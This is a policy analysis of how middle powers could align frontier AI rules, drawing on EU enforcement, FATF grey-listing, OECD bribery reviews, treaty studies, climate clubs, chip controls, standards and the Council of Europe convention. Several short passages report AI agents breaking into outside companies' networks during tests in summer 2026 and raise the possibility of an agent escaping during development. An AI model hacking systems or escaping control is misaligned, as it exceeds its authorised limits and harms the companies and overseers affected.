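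Schwab and colleagues reply that middle powers have already made most of this change. Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 concern how people use a system and only 24 concern what a model can do. Most duties fall on the organisations that buy, supervise or deploy AI. Schwab and colleagues also think governments can close some important gaps without a treaty. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. A legislature could give its own evaluation body that power.

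The reply is consistent with much of Leicht's description. Outside the EU, middle powers mostly don't impose binding rules on frontier developers, whether by choice or because they are too weak. But so few have tried that the study can't show they would fail. South Korea has come closest, though its fines are tiny and it has not begun to impose them.

The EU is therefore the best test, and the evidence since Leicht wrote is mixed. The EU delayed its high-risk rules, as a sceptic would expect, but kept those for frontier models on schedule, and the AI Office may soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. If it fines an American developer and the fine survives pressure from Washington, Leicht's central claim will look much weaker. If it drops the cases under that pressure, other governments will conclude that they can't enforce such rules against American developers either.

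Leicht's argument also depends on how much a rule burdens the developer. It is strong for limits on training or a power to block a release, because a company would lose enough to seek Washington's help. It is much weaker for incident reports, which the leading developers already have to file in California and the EU. Sending a copy to Seoul or Ottawa would take them little extra work. A law protecting a company's local staff from retaliation would burden it even less.

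Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers could have more influence together. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that they cannot enforce a pause in AI development but can draft standards that rival great powers would not propose to each other. Schwab and colleagues suggest that middle powers could also use government purchasing. If Japan, South Korea and Canada all asked suppliers for the same test results, a developer would have to produce them only once and would find it harder to refuse each country. Japan's ministries have already written a check sheet that the others could copy.

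## Do peer review and public reporting bring rules closer?

Middle powers could agree to ask developers for the same test results, but nobody yet checks whether governments keep the AI safety commitments they sign. One way to check is peer review, in which other states, or a body they have set up, assess one state's record. Bank regulators already review one another's rules this way through the Basel assessments.

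A review can change what a government does by showing voters the gap between its international commitments and its domestic rules, which they would otherwise rarely hear about. It gives campaigners and opposition legislators an outside document to quote. Investors may read a bad report as a warning and charge the country more to borrow. Officials also learn from seeing how their counterparts abroad do the same job.

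The first two effects depend on critics at home, and the third depends on outsiders with money at stake. Two long-running review systems help to separate them, because banks act on the results of money-laundering reviews, while no comparable group acts on the results of bribery reviews.

### The money-laundering list

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop criminals from moving their profits through banks, and extended its work to terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. Under its 40 recommendations, which are soft law, governments should, for example, make banks verify who their customers are. The FATF has only about 40 members, but 205 jurisdictions have committed to the recommendations, most of them through regional bodies, according to its *Consolidated assessment ratings*.

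Assessors visit each country and write a report called a mutual evaluation. An FATF leaflet explains that they give two sets of grades. For the first, they grade the country's law against each of the 40 recommendations, from "non-compliant" to "compliant". For the second, they rate results on 11 outcomes, from low to high effectiveness, and the country has to prove that its measures work. The Basel assessors give only the first kind of grade.

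A country with enough failing grades becomes a candidate for the FATF's public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually known as the grey list. If it does too little to improve in the time it is given, the FATF lists it and agrees a plan of reforms that it must finish to get off the list. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 places in June, including Angola and Yemen, and the FATF removed four of them in October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A separate, harsher list contains Iran, North Korea and Burma. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea, so being on the grey list carries no official penalty.

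The political scientist Julia Morse studied whether the FATF's grey list leads countries to pass laws against financing terrorism sooner. About 20 countries had strong laws of this kind in 2009, and more than 100 had them six years later. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse reported that almost all the listed countries had a strong law within five years of listing, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which the FATF did not list, moved more slowly than some poorer countries that it did list.

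A country generally has to pass the missing law to get off the list, so this is not a clean experiment. But the selection effect is less of a worry here than it was for the IMF commitments, because the FATF picked countries that lagged, and none of those it went on to list had a strong law in 2009.

### Did the banks do it?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes the effect to banks. Regulators fine banks that handle dirty money, so banks in places like London and New York use the grey list as a simple measure of which countries are risky. They check payments from a listed country more closely, charge more for them or stop handling them. Banks and businesses in the listed country bear the cost and lobby their government to pass the law. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad were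 important advocates of reform. Morse also found that countries changed their laws fastest where cross-border banking mattered most.

In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (2020), Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance challenged the claim that money leaves listed countries. Morse had data on 47 listed countries, but the analysis of bank flows dropped any observation with a missing value, which left only 10 countries. When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the control variables and restored all 47, the fall in foreign bank money was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They also found no effect on foreign investment in shares and bonds. They suggest that embarrassment, persuasion and the spread of practical knowledge may explain more of the FATF's influence.

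Later work supports Morse. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a large fall in money entering listed countries. Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, puts the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, which would be $260 million to $520 million for a country that produces $20 billion a quarter. Leaving the list restored only 40 to 70 percent of the loss.

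The size of the loss is therefore still in dispute, but a banking association that expects foreign banks to pull out has reason to lobby for a law even if few ever do. The finding on legislation is also based on different data from the finding on bank flows, so the critique does little to weaken it.

### Laws passed, crimes unsolved

The FATF grades countries separately on whether they adopt its recommendations and on whether the resulting rules work, and countries do much better on the first. By its 2022 stocktaking, 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put the recommendations into their rules, up from 36 percent in 2012, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* notes that 52 percent of countries had the laws needed to find out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent were achieving those laws' aims.

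Nobody has shown that the list reduces crime. Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, points out that Morse's book does not test this, as Morse acknowledges. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025) reports preliminary results showing that terrorism was still rising in listed countries three years after listing. That does not prove that the reforms failed, because the countries with the worst terrorism problems may be the most likely to be listed.

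The list has also done harm. Some banks stopped serving poor countries, and for a time Vanuatu and Nauru had no foreign bank willing to deal with them. Insight Threat Intelligence counted 87 countries that had been on the list at some point up to June 2025, and more of the countries listed that month were in Africa than in any other region. In October 2024 the FATF (2024) changed its criteria so that it reviews its own members, rich countries, and countries with large financial sectors first. The least developed countries now go under review only if they pose a significant risk.

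### Bribery without a blacklist

In the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, governments promised to make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. The treaty is binding and has 46 parties, but it sets no penalty for breaking it. A working group of all the parties reviews each country in four phases. It checks whether the law meets the convention's terms in the first phase and whether the authorities can apply it in the second, then concentrates on enforcement in the last two. Two other countries lead each review and visit the country to question prosecutors, companies, lawyers and campaigners. The working group publishes the report, and the country under review cannot veto it.

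Britain ratified the convention in 1998 without passing a new law, because ministers thought statutes passed between 1889 and 1916 were enough. The first reviewers doubted this. Parliament extended the old offences to bribery abroad in 2001, but a fuller bill failed in 2003 after a parliamentary committee criticised it. In 2005 the working group again asked for a modern law, and noted that Britain had not prosecuted anyone for bribing a foreign official.

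In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped its investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, after the Saudi government threatened to stop sharing intelligence. The convention forbids governments to let relations with another state influence such decisions. The working group ordered an extra review of Britain. In an unusually blunt report in October 2008, it warned that foreign partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully, which would have cost those companies money.

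Ministers published a draft bill five months later, and the Bribery Act became law in April 2010. It made a company criminally liable for failing to prevent bribery by people working for it, unless it had adequate procedures in place. Australia has since created a similar offence.

The reviewers were not the only cause. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed a new bribery law in 1998 and again in November 2008. American prosecutors were also pursuing BAE. As at the Bonn summit, outside pressure seems to have helped people inside the country who already had a plan. Even so, the law came more than ten years after ratification.

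The reviews have done much less for enforcement. The campaign group Transparency International, which rates how actively the main exporting countries enforce their bribery laws, put seven in its top category in 2018, four in 2020 and two, the United States and Switzerland, in 2022. Britain had dropped out, although it had one of the strictest laws. According to OECD figures from the early 2020s, around half of the parties had never punished anyone for bribing a foreign official. In February 2025 Donald Trump paused enforcement of the American law for several months, and prosecutors resumed under narrower guidelines.

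In both systems, reviewers helped close adoption gaps but had far less success with outcome gaps. Legislators can pass a law once and show it to the reviewers, while prosecutors have to take on powerful companies year after year.

### Who checks AI promises?

Several arrangements for AI look like these reviews, but none of them examines whether a state has kept its summit promises.

The reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which the OECD has run since February 2025, comes closest in form to peer review and public reporting. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify risks, protect their models, manage incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The OECD does not verify the answers, and companies that don't take part face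 no penalty.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the clearest case in AI of officials learning from their peers. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and brings together the testing institutes of ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. In its joint tests, several institutes run the same evaluation on the same model, in different languages or on AI agents, and compare the results. The aim is to improve their methods, not to rank models or governments. Small choices, such as how many attempts an agent gets at a task, can change a score, so countries would need this work before they could rely on one another's tests.

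Two expert panels summarise research, one for the International AI Safety Report and one that the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025. The UN panel may offer policy-relevant evidence but may not tell governments what to do. It released an assessment in July 2026, during the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). Governments discuss AI policy at the Dialogue but do not examine one another's records there.

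The AI summits have no permanent staff who could run peer reviews. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes a series with informal rules, an ad hoc secretariat and an agenda that each host sets. CCG Delhi, an Indian research centre, noted that the New Delhi Declaration did not set up a way to track voluntary commitments.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, promised after the New Delhi summit to track what governments and companies had agreed at each summit and how far they had carried it out (Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum*). In July it announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations record their own actions, and a yearly independent report based on those records. The hub is due to open to the public in spring 2027 (Partnership on AI, 2026). Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the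 field has plenty of principles and that "what it lacks is proof". Because organisations write their own records, the hub will supply little proof unless the independent report tests them.

Outside groups already judge companies. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) mentions a civil-society tracker of the commitments companies made in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, gives developers letter grades in its AI Safety Index. The Global Index on Responsible AI scores governments, but not on whether they kept their summit promises.

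| Arrangement | Whom or what it examines | Who supplies the facts | Does it grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies | The companies | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Models and testing methods | The institutes | No |
| International AI Safety Report and UN panel | Research on AI | Independent experts | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody | Governments, in discussion | No |
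| Partnership on AI's hub and report | Organisations; summit commitments promised | The organisations, then independent assessors | Not announced |
| AI Safety Index | Companies | The institute and outside experts | Yes |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Governments | Researchers | Yes, but not on summit promises |

### A graded review of incident reporting

If the governments behind the September 2026 Call agreed to review one another on a single promise, "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", they could give each country one grade for its rules and another for its results, as the FATF does.

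| Question | Evidence | How a government could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers report serious incidents, by a deadline and with a penalty? | The law | Define "serious" so narrowly that almost nothing counts |
| Does the duty cover accidents during testing and internal use? | The law and official guidance | Promise guidance that never appears |
| Does an office read the reports and follow them up? | Budget, case files, interviews with staff | Count cybersecurity officials who never handle AI cases |
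| Do developers actually report? | Reports received, compared with an independent list of incidents | Present a low number as proof of safety |
| Does the government warn other countries? | Messages that foreign regulators received | Share trivial cases and classify the serious ones |

The first answer is the hardest to fake, and the fourth is the easiest, because zero reports in a year can mean either that no incidents happened or that developers didn't report them. Reviewers can get round this by making their own list of incidents from journalists, security researchers and victims. Suppose they find 15 serious incidents that developers should have reported, and the regulator had received reports of only 5. Developers then seem to report about a third of incidents, so if the regulator has 10 reports in all, the true number is probably near 30.

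That estimate probably makes the government look better than it should. Spectacular accidents tend to reach both the newspapers and the regulator, while quiet ones reach neither, so the two lists overlap more than they would by chance. A better check would use other regulators' files. The leading developers already have to report serious incidents to California and the EU. If the EU received a report about a model that is also on sale in the country under review, the reviewers could ask why that country's regulator had not received one. This would require regulators to share confidential files.

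Some countries would be easy to grade. Canada signed the Call but has no reporting duty for developers, so it would fail on its rules and have no results to assess. Britain would be harder to grade because it has only recognised the value of better reporting. Reviewers can't hold a government to a promise that weak, so they would need to measure every country against a common standard, or governments could avoid a bad grade by committing to less.

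### Powerful states and unread reports

Reviewers tend to go easy on powerful countries. The FATF has never put the United States, China or any G7 member on its grey list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put Russia on its grey or black list.

But powerful countries do get bad grades. The Basel Committee gave the EU the second-lowest overall mark, and the bribery working group criticised Britain for years. Zerden reports Morse's finding that at least 18 official allies of the United States have been on the grey list, which suggests that a fixed threshold makes it harder for governments to protect their allies. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade on identifying the owners of companies. Congress responded with a law that required most companies to disclose their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American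 companies. So a review can embarrass Washington into passing a law, but it can't stop a later government from undoing most of it.

The United States may also refuse an AI review. Reviewers could still grade its rules, since federal and state laws are public, but they could not see the incident files needed to grade results.

Another complaint is that governments ignore reports that have no consequences. The French safety group CeSIA has already said that the Paris Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported. Climate reporting seems to support this complaint, because governments have filed reports for years without closing the gap. But UN reviewers do not grade countries on their climate targets, whereas the bribery reviewers told Britain by name that its law was inadequate, and repeated this until Britain changed the law. Even then, the reviewers needed the BAE scandal and allies in Britain.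 The summer's break-ins have been scandals for AI, and a British parliamentary committee has already listed gaps.

The FATF's influence over banks would be hard to reproduce with AI. A bank avoids a grey-listed country because its own regulator may fine it for handling an illicit payment. A hospital buying an AI model cares whether the model is safe, but has little reason to care whether the developer's country collects incident reports. Insurers and large corporate buyers might come to use grades of developers when deciding whom to do business with, but grades of governments would have to work mainly through domestic politics.

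Reviews are also far too slow for AI. The FATF's new cycle takes six years, and earlier ones took about ten. Reviewers could work faster by separating the two grades. They could grade a country's rules every year from published texts and visit only every few years to assess results. The first grades on the rules could be ready for the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, because reviewers would not need any government's permission to read its laws.

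## Do market access, standards or treaties bring rules closer?

Market-access conditions can penalize a country economically for staying outside an agreement, whereas peer reviewers can only embarrass its government. Technical standards give regulators in different countries the same tests to apply, and a treaty turns a promise into a legal duty. Treaties are the best place to start because researchers have studied them most.

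### Which treaties have worked?

The broadest evidence comes from a ten-year project that the lawyer Steven Hoffman led at York University in Toronto. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

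The studies measured different things, such as child labour and migration, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty that cut pollution by 4 percent with a standard error of 2 and one that raised trade by 30 percent with a standard error of 15 would both have a Z of 2. The combined result shows how clearly treaties' effects stand out from chance, but not how large they are.

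The study found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. Countries in the Convention on the Rights of the Child even had more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest, much as Hathaway does, that repressive governments may sign for diplomatic credit.

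The team also compared four features that negotiators can add to a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, meaning sanctions such as fines or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of the four linked to better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it.

One likely reason is that a government can punish a trade partner without harming anyone else. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled against them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how the EU then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in American elections. George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU's took effect. A government that responds to a broken climate promise by raising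 its own emissions hurts every country, including itself. Frontier AI is more like climate in this respect, because a government that stops testing models when a rival stops makes its own people less safe.

These findings share the selection problem that affected research on IMF commitments. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) reran 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies on subjects with little or no link to trade, such as torture and literacy. It added a variable to each for membership in the WTO or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Chance alone should have produced nine or ten significant results, but there were more than three times as many, and membership even appeared to reduce torture. Countries that join the WTO probably differ from others in ways the data do not capture.

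This casts doubt on the Hoffman project's surprising result that GATT had one of the largest benefits for child labour of any treaty. It casts less doubt on the finding that other treaties failed, because governments that already plan to comply tend to join first, which should make treaties look more effective than they are.

The project found larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification, and none when they measured from its entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiation itself may persuade governments. Another explanation is that governments often change their laws before they ratify. Britain did this with Convention 108, so a researcher who compared British law just before and after the treaty took effect there would have found no change.

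The analysis also leaves out soft law, such as the Basel accords and the money-laundering recommendations. Its finding that oversight and transparency do not help should concern anyone designing an AI treaty, but it does not cover graded reviews that banks help enforce.

### Making it expensive to stay out

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade with outsiders in ozone-depleting chemicals or products that contain them. Suppose ten countries of equal size make refrigerators with these chemicals and sell them to one another. If two join, an outsider loses two of its nine export markets and may decide to stay out, but if eight join, it loses eight. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point of this kind, after which the remaining countries had little choice but to join.

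Barrett noted that, by 2008, members had never had to impose the ban. Outsiders believed the threat because members would have gained by carrying it out, as the ban would have stopped production from moving abroad. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, and had put $2.27 billion into a fund for this by July 2007. The chemical companies that made the old products were well placed to sell the replacements.

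Negotiators had also planned to ban goods made *with* the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that a factory had cleaned with a banned solvent. Experts concluded that this was not feasible, and members dropped the idea. AI regulators have the same problem, because they can test what a finished model does but can't tell from it whether an agent escaped during its development.

Trade measures may strengthen other agreements too. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* covers 647 environmental agreements and finds that those restricting economic activity gained more amendments and more members. But negotiators might put trade restrictions mainly into agreements that governments already take seriously.

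In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed applying the same idea to emissions. If ten equal countries each set a carbon price in their own interest, each counts only its own tenth of the damage, so the price is a tenth of what it should be. Under his proposal, a group of countries would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The table shows his model's estimates for the United States when the price is $25 a tonne and all other rich countries have joined.

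| Annual effect on the United States, in billions of 2011 dollars | If it joins | If it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent tariff on outsiders | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States does best by staying out of a climate agreement. It spends only $0.3 billion on cutting emissions and avoids $7.3 billion of climate damage, mostly because other countries cut theirs. If it joins, it spends $11.9 billion to avoid $10.7 billion of damage. With the tariff, it does better by joining, because it would lose $15.6 billion in trade as an outsider but gain $36.7 billion as a member by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders.

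Most of that gain comes from the tariff rather than the climate, and the model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Barrett warned that countries that thought a climate agreement unfair might start a trade war. The small tariff is enough only for carbon prices up to about $50. In a later model, Bourany (2024) finds that the best club would include every country but Russia, with a carbon tax of $100 and a 50 percent tariff on outsiders.

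The EU's carbon border charge is the nearest real example, though it applies to the carbon emitted in making certain goods, not to everything a country exports. It has covered imports such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser since January 2026, after two years in which importers only had to report emissions. When the charge takes full effect in 2034, an importer would owe €64 per tonne of cement if making each tonne emitted 0.8 tonnes of CO2 and the EU's carbon price were €80 per tonne of CO2. If the producer had already paid a carbon price of €20 at home, the importer would owe €48.

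That deduction gives foreign governments a reason to set their own carbon price, because they can keep money that would otherwise go to Brussels. In 2025 Turkey passed a climate law that provides for an emissions market, and China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium. Both had planned carbon markets before, so the charge may have only sped them up. It is too early to look for an effect on emissions, because importers do not buy their first certificates until February 2027 and pay only 2.5 percent of the full charge on 2026 imports. Russia has challenged the charge at the WTO.

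A country could require tests before an AI model goes on sale but accept tests that the developer had already passed under an equivalent law in its home country. Like the EU's adequacy decisions on data, this would reward governments that adopted such a law.

### One model, different paperwork

The Brussels Effect depends on companies finding it costly to treat each market separately. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph (2026) that AI companies can do so cheaply. Under the GDPR, firms rebuilt the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had little reason to keep less protective systems for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it, for example by giving European customers a full risk assessment and others a short summary.

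Companies could limit GDPR compliance to some of their users more easily than this comparison implies. Facebook did so by moving most of its users outside Europe to its American parent. Christoph makes one exception, for frontier models whose developers might have to change the model itself. Schwab and colleagues also cite a reply by Iradukunda (2025), who argues that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice will find it cheaper to apply its safety measures worldwide than to build a version of the model for each market, because the measures all apply to the model.

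Only some safety measures adopted for one country's market carry over to others. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with pathogens will probably sell that model everywhere. If it instead blocks such requests with a separate filter, it can easily switch the filter off in one country. Rules that require testing can also have effects in other markets. If an evaluator in Brussels finds that a model can hack a power grid, the developer will still know this when it sells the model in Brazil, though Brazilian officials may never hear of it.

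The four promises therefore spread to different degrees. Outside testing in one large market benefits other countries even if they have no law. Incident reports reach only the regulators who require them and any others those regulators share them with. Whistleblower protection covers staff in the country that passes it. A limit on risk reaches furthest if it stops a company from finishing a model, but a company that has already built one can choose not to sell it in the strict market. A single large market can change how companies behave without bringing other countries' laws any closer.

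### Chips, models and who gets shut out

Governments could also make access to AI conditional on safety rules. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The states that control these exports could supply only countries that have, for example, a testing law.

The United States has come closest to such a system, though for other purposes. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 Joe Biden's government published a rule that would have capped sales to most other countries, but let approved companies exceed the caps if they met security requirements. Those requirements covered theft and smuggling, not testing the models. Donald Trump's government scrapped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

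Control over chips gives the most leverage to the United States, the country that other governments would most need to persuade. The Netherlands has limited freedom to use ASML as leverage against Washington, because the company's chipmaking machines contain American parts. Using access to models as leverage is harder still, because a country that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one.

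Middle powers can threaten to shut a developer out of their markets, but several may need to act together for the threat to work. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in each of five countries, and a new safety rule would cost it $3 billion a year. It would leave any one country rather than comply. If four act together, leaving would cost it $4 billion a year, so it should comply. But the four would have to be willing to go without the model. Members of Nordhaus's climate club make money by punishing outsiders, but these countries would harm their own hospitals and businesses, and the first to drop the rule would get the model back.

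Poorer countries have the least leverage over an AI club's rules and the most to lose from exclusion. A country with a small market cannot credibly threaten to restrict access to it, and a willing government with few technical staff might still fail to meet the club's conditions. Its hospitals could then lose access to good models because its ministry could not afford an evaluator. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by giving developing countries money and easier early targets. An AI club could pay for poorer countries' testing staff or accept another member's test results.

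### How a standard becomes law

A technical standard is voluntary until a government refers to it in a law, a regulation or a contract. A regulation on toys might require them to be safe and name the standard that describes how to test them. If it names a particular edition, lawmakers have to act again to adopt a newer one. If it names no edition, later changes apply automatically, which keeps the rule current but in effect lets a committee of engineers amend the law. The AI Act's presumption of conformity gives standards less force, because companies may still prove compliance in another way.

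Trade law also pushes countries towards the same standards. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade generally requires members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. But the agreement covers goods, and it is unclear how far it applies to a model that a company sells over the internet.

Governments can also spread a standard through what they buy. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An American executive order and purchasing rules made it a common requirement without a treaty. Wasi and colleagues propose similar labels for AI, which would let regulators compare models while each country kept its own legal limits. The labels would cover bias, energy use and the sources of training data, but a regulator worried about pathogens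 or loss of control would need different measures.

The two main international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, have published several AI standards together. Under the best known, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, an organisation should have a policy for managing AI, assess risks, assign responsibilities and review its performance, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. Others cover vocabulary, risk management, impact assessments and auditors.

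None of these standards limits how dangerous a frontier model may be. Two developers could both have a 42001 certificate even if one releases a model that the other would hold back. The security standard ISO 27001, which helped companies comply with the GDPR, covers how an organisation works. Wasi and colleagues argue that an AI standard also has to cover how a model behaves, which can change when the model is asked an unfamiliar question.

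European standards are meant to be more exact, but so far only the quality management standard has appeared, and frontier developers rely on the Code of Practice instead. California's SB 53 refers to standards more loosely, requiring large developers to explain how they take account of national and international ones. If a good standard for testing frontier models appeared, Californian and European regulators could both use it without new legislation.

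Standards can also exclude people. Most of the experts who write them work for companies that can pay for their travel and time. Wasi and colleagues warn that incumbents can shape a standard to suit themselves, and that small firms and poorer countries may be unable to pay for compliance. The researchers want open standards, free tools and help for regulators. A standard is still the easiest way to make two countries' laws compatible, because a legislature can adopt a test without agreeing with the other country about why the test matters.

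### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first international AI treaty meant to be legally binding. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories as of June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. By then, only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

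The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would count only toward the total of five. Once these conditions are met, there is a three-month wait, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. If four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified on 15 January 2027, it would take effect on 1 May.

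States that join the convention must make sure AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must give people harmed by AI a way to complain, tell people where appropriate that they are dealing with a machine, and require those responsible to assess and reduce risks. This includes testing systems before use, but only "where appropriate", a qualification that also weakens the Paris Declaration. The convention sets no risk thresholds and does not require developers to report incidents to a regulator.

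The convention fully covers public authorities and companies that act for them. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the rules and Ukraine to take other measures, while the EU will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act. The three could therefore ratify the same text and take on noticeably different duties.

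The exemptions matter even more for frontier AI. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The model break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests, so a government that wanted to apply the convention to them would have to argue that hacking an outside company could interfere with one of these.

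Member states will report to a conference of the parties, but the convention has no sanctions. Judging by the Hoffman project's findings, it is therefore unlikely to have a measurable effect. Its likely benefit is to set a minimum that a later government would find awkward to drop, though this benefit is small for the EU, which already has a stricter law.

The negotiations were also unrepresentative. According to Schwab and colleagues, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part, five of them from Latin America and none from Africa. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final. By contrast, 193 countries have endorsed UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes the recommendation as a political commitment without legal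 force.

### What governments plan for 2027

For the Manchester Compact that Andy Burnham wants from the G20 in 2027, the Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

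None of this would be binding, because G20 declarations are soft law. Governments could verify the second and third guardrails fairly easily, by comparing the incident reports that different regulators received and asking evaluators whether companies gave them access, but nobody has a test that could confirm the first. The list omits two of the four earlier promises, risk thresholds and whistleblower protection. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. If those standards include a measurable test, the Compact could require more than the Paris Declaration does.

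On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue it. A General Assembly resolution would not bind states, and a treaty would bind only those that ratified it, which after a year would probably be very few. Nuclear inspectors can check compliance by weighing uranium and comparing it with a state's records, but AI overseers would need access to companies' computers and test results, most of them in the United States and China. Poirier and Hoffman also found that treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effect, while those from economic bodies such as the OECD and the WTO did.

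Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five members seemed to have more impact than those with hundreds. This may be relevant to talks between the United States and China, although the Hoffman project did not cover treaties between only two countries. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a Stanford University study in November 2026 concluded that AI rules will work only if these two countries cooperate, and criticized both for treating AI as a race they must win.

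Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, neither government put that in a written statement after the talks, so nothing is binding and it is hard to say exactly what they promised.

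That promise would be almost impossible to verify, because an inspector looking at a missile system can't tell whether an officer considered a target or just pressed a button. In September, Axios reported, the two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. This is easier to check because each side can tell whether the other uses it, particularly if an agent from one country's laboratory breaks into the other's networks. Outsiders would probably learn little, but a warning can be useful to the two governments without being public.

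### Comparing the mechanisms

The table compares these mechanisms and includes graded peer review for reference. Feasibility means the chance that enough governments would adopt the mechanism for frontier AI in the next few years.

| Mechanism | Evidence that it changes what states do | Cost to states | Feasibility for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-access condition | Good for privacy laws in smaller economies; weak for the United States | Companies may delay or withhold models | Good in large markets, for testing and incident reports |
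| Trade penalty on outsiders | Strong for ozone; mostly models for climate | Retaliation and higher prices | Poor while the United States and China stay out |
| Withholding chips or models | Little evidence on safety rules | Lost exports, smuggling and resentment | Poor: few states control supply, and they use it for other aims |
| Technical standards | Good for common procedures; little on risk limits | Low, but poorer states need expert help | Good for test methods and reporting formats |
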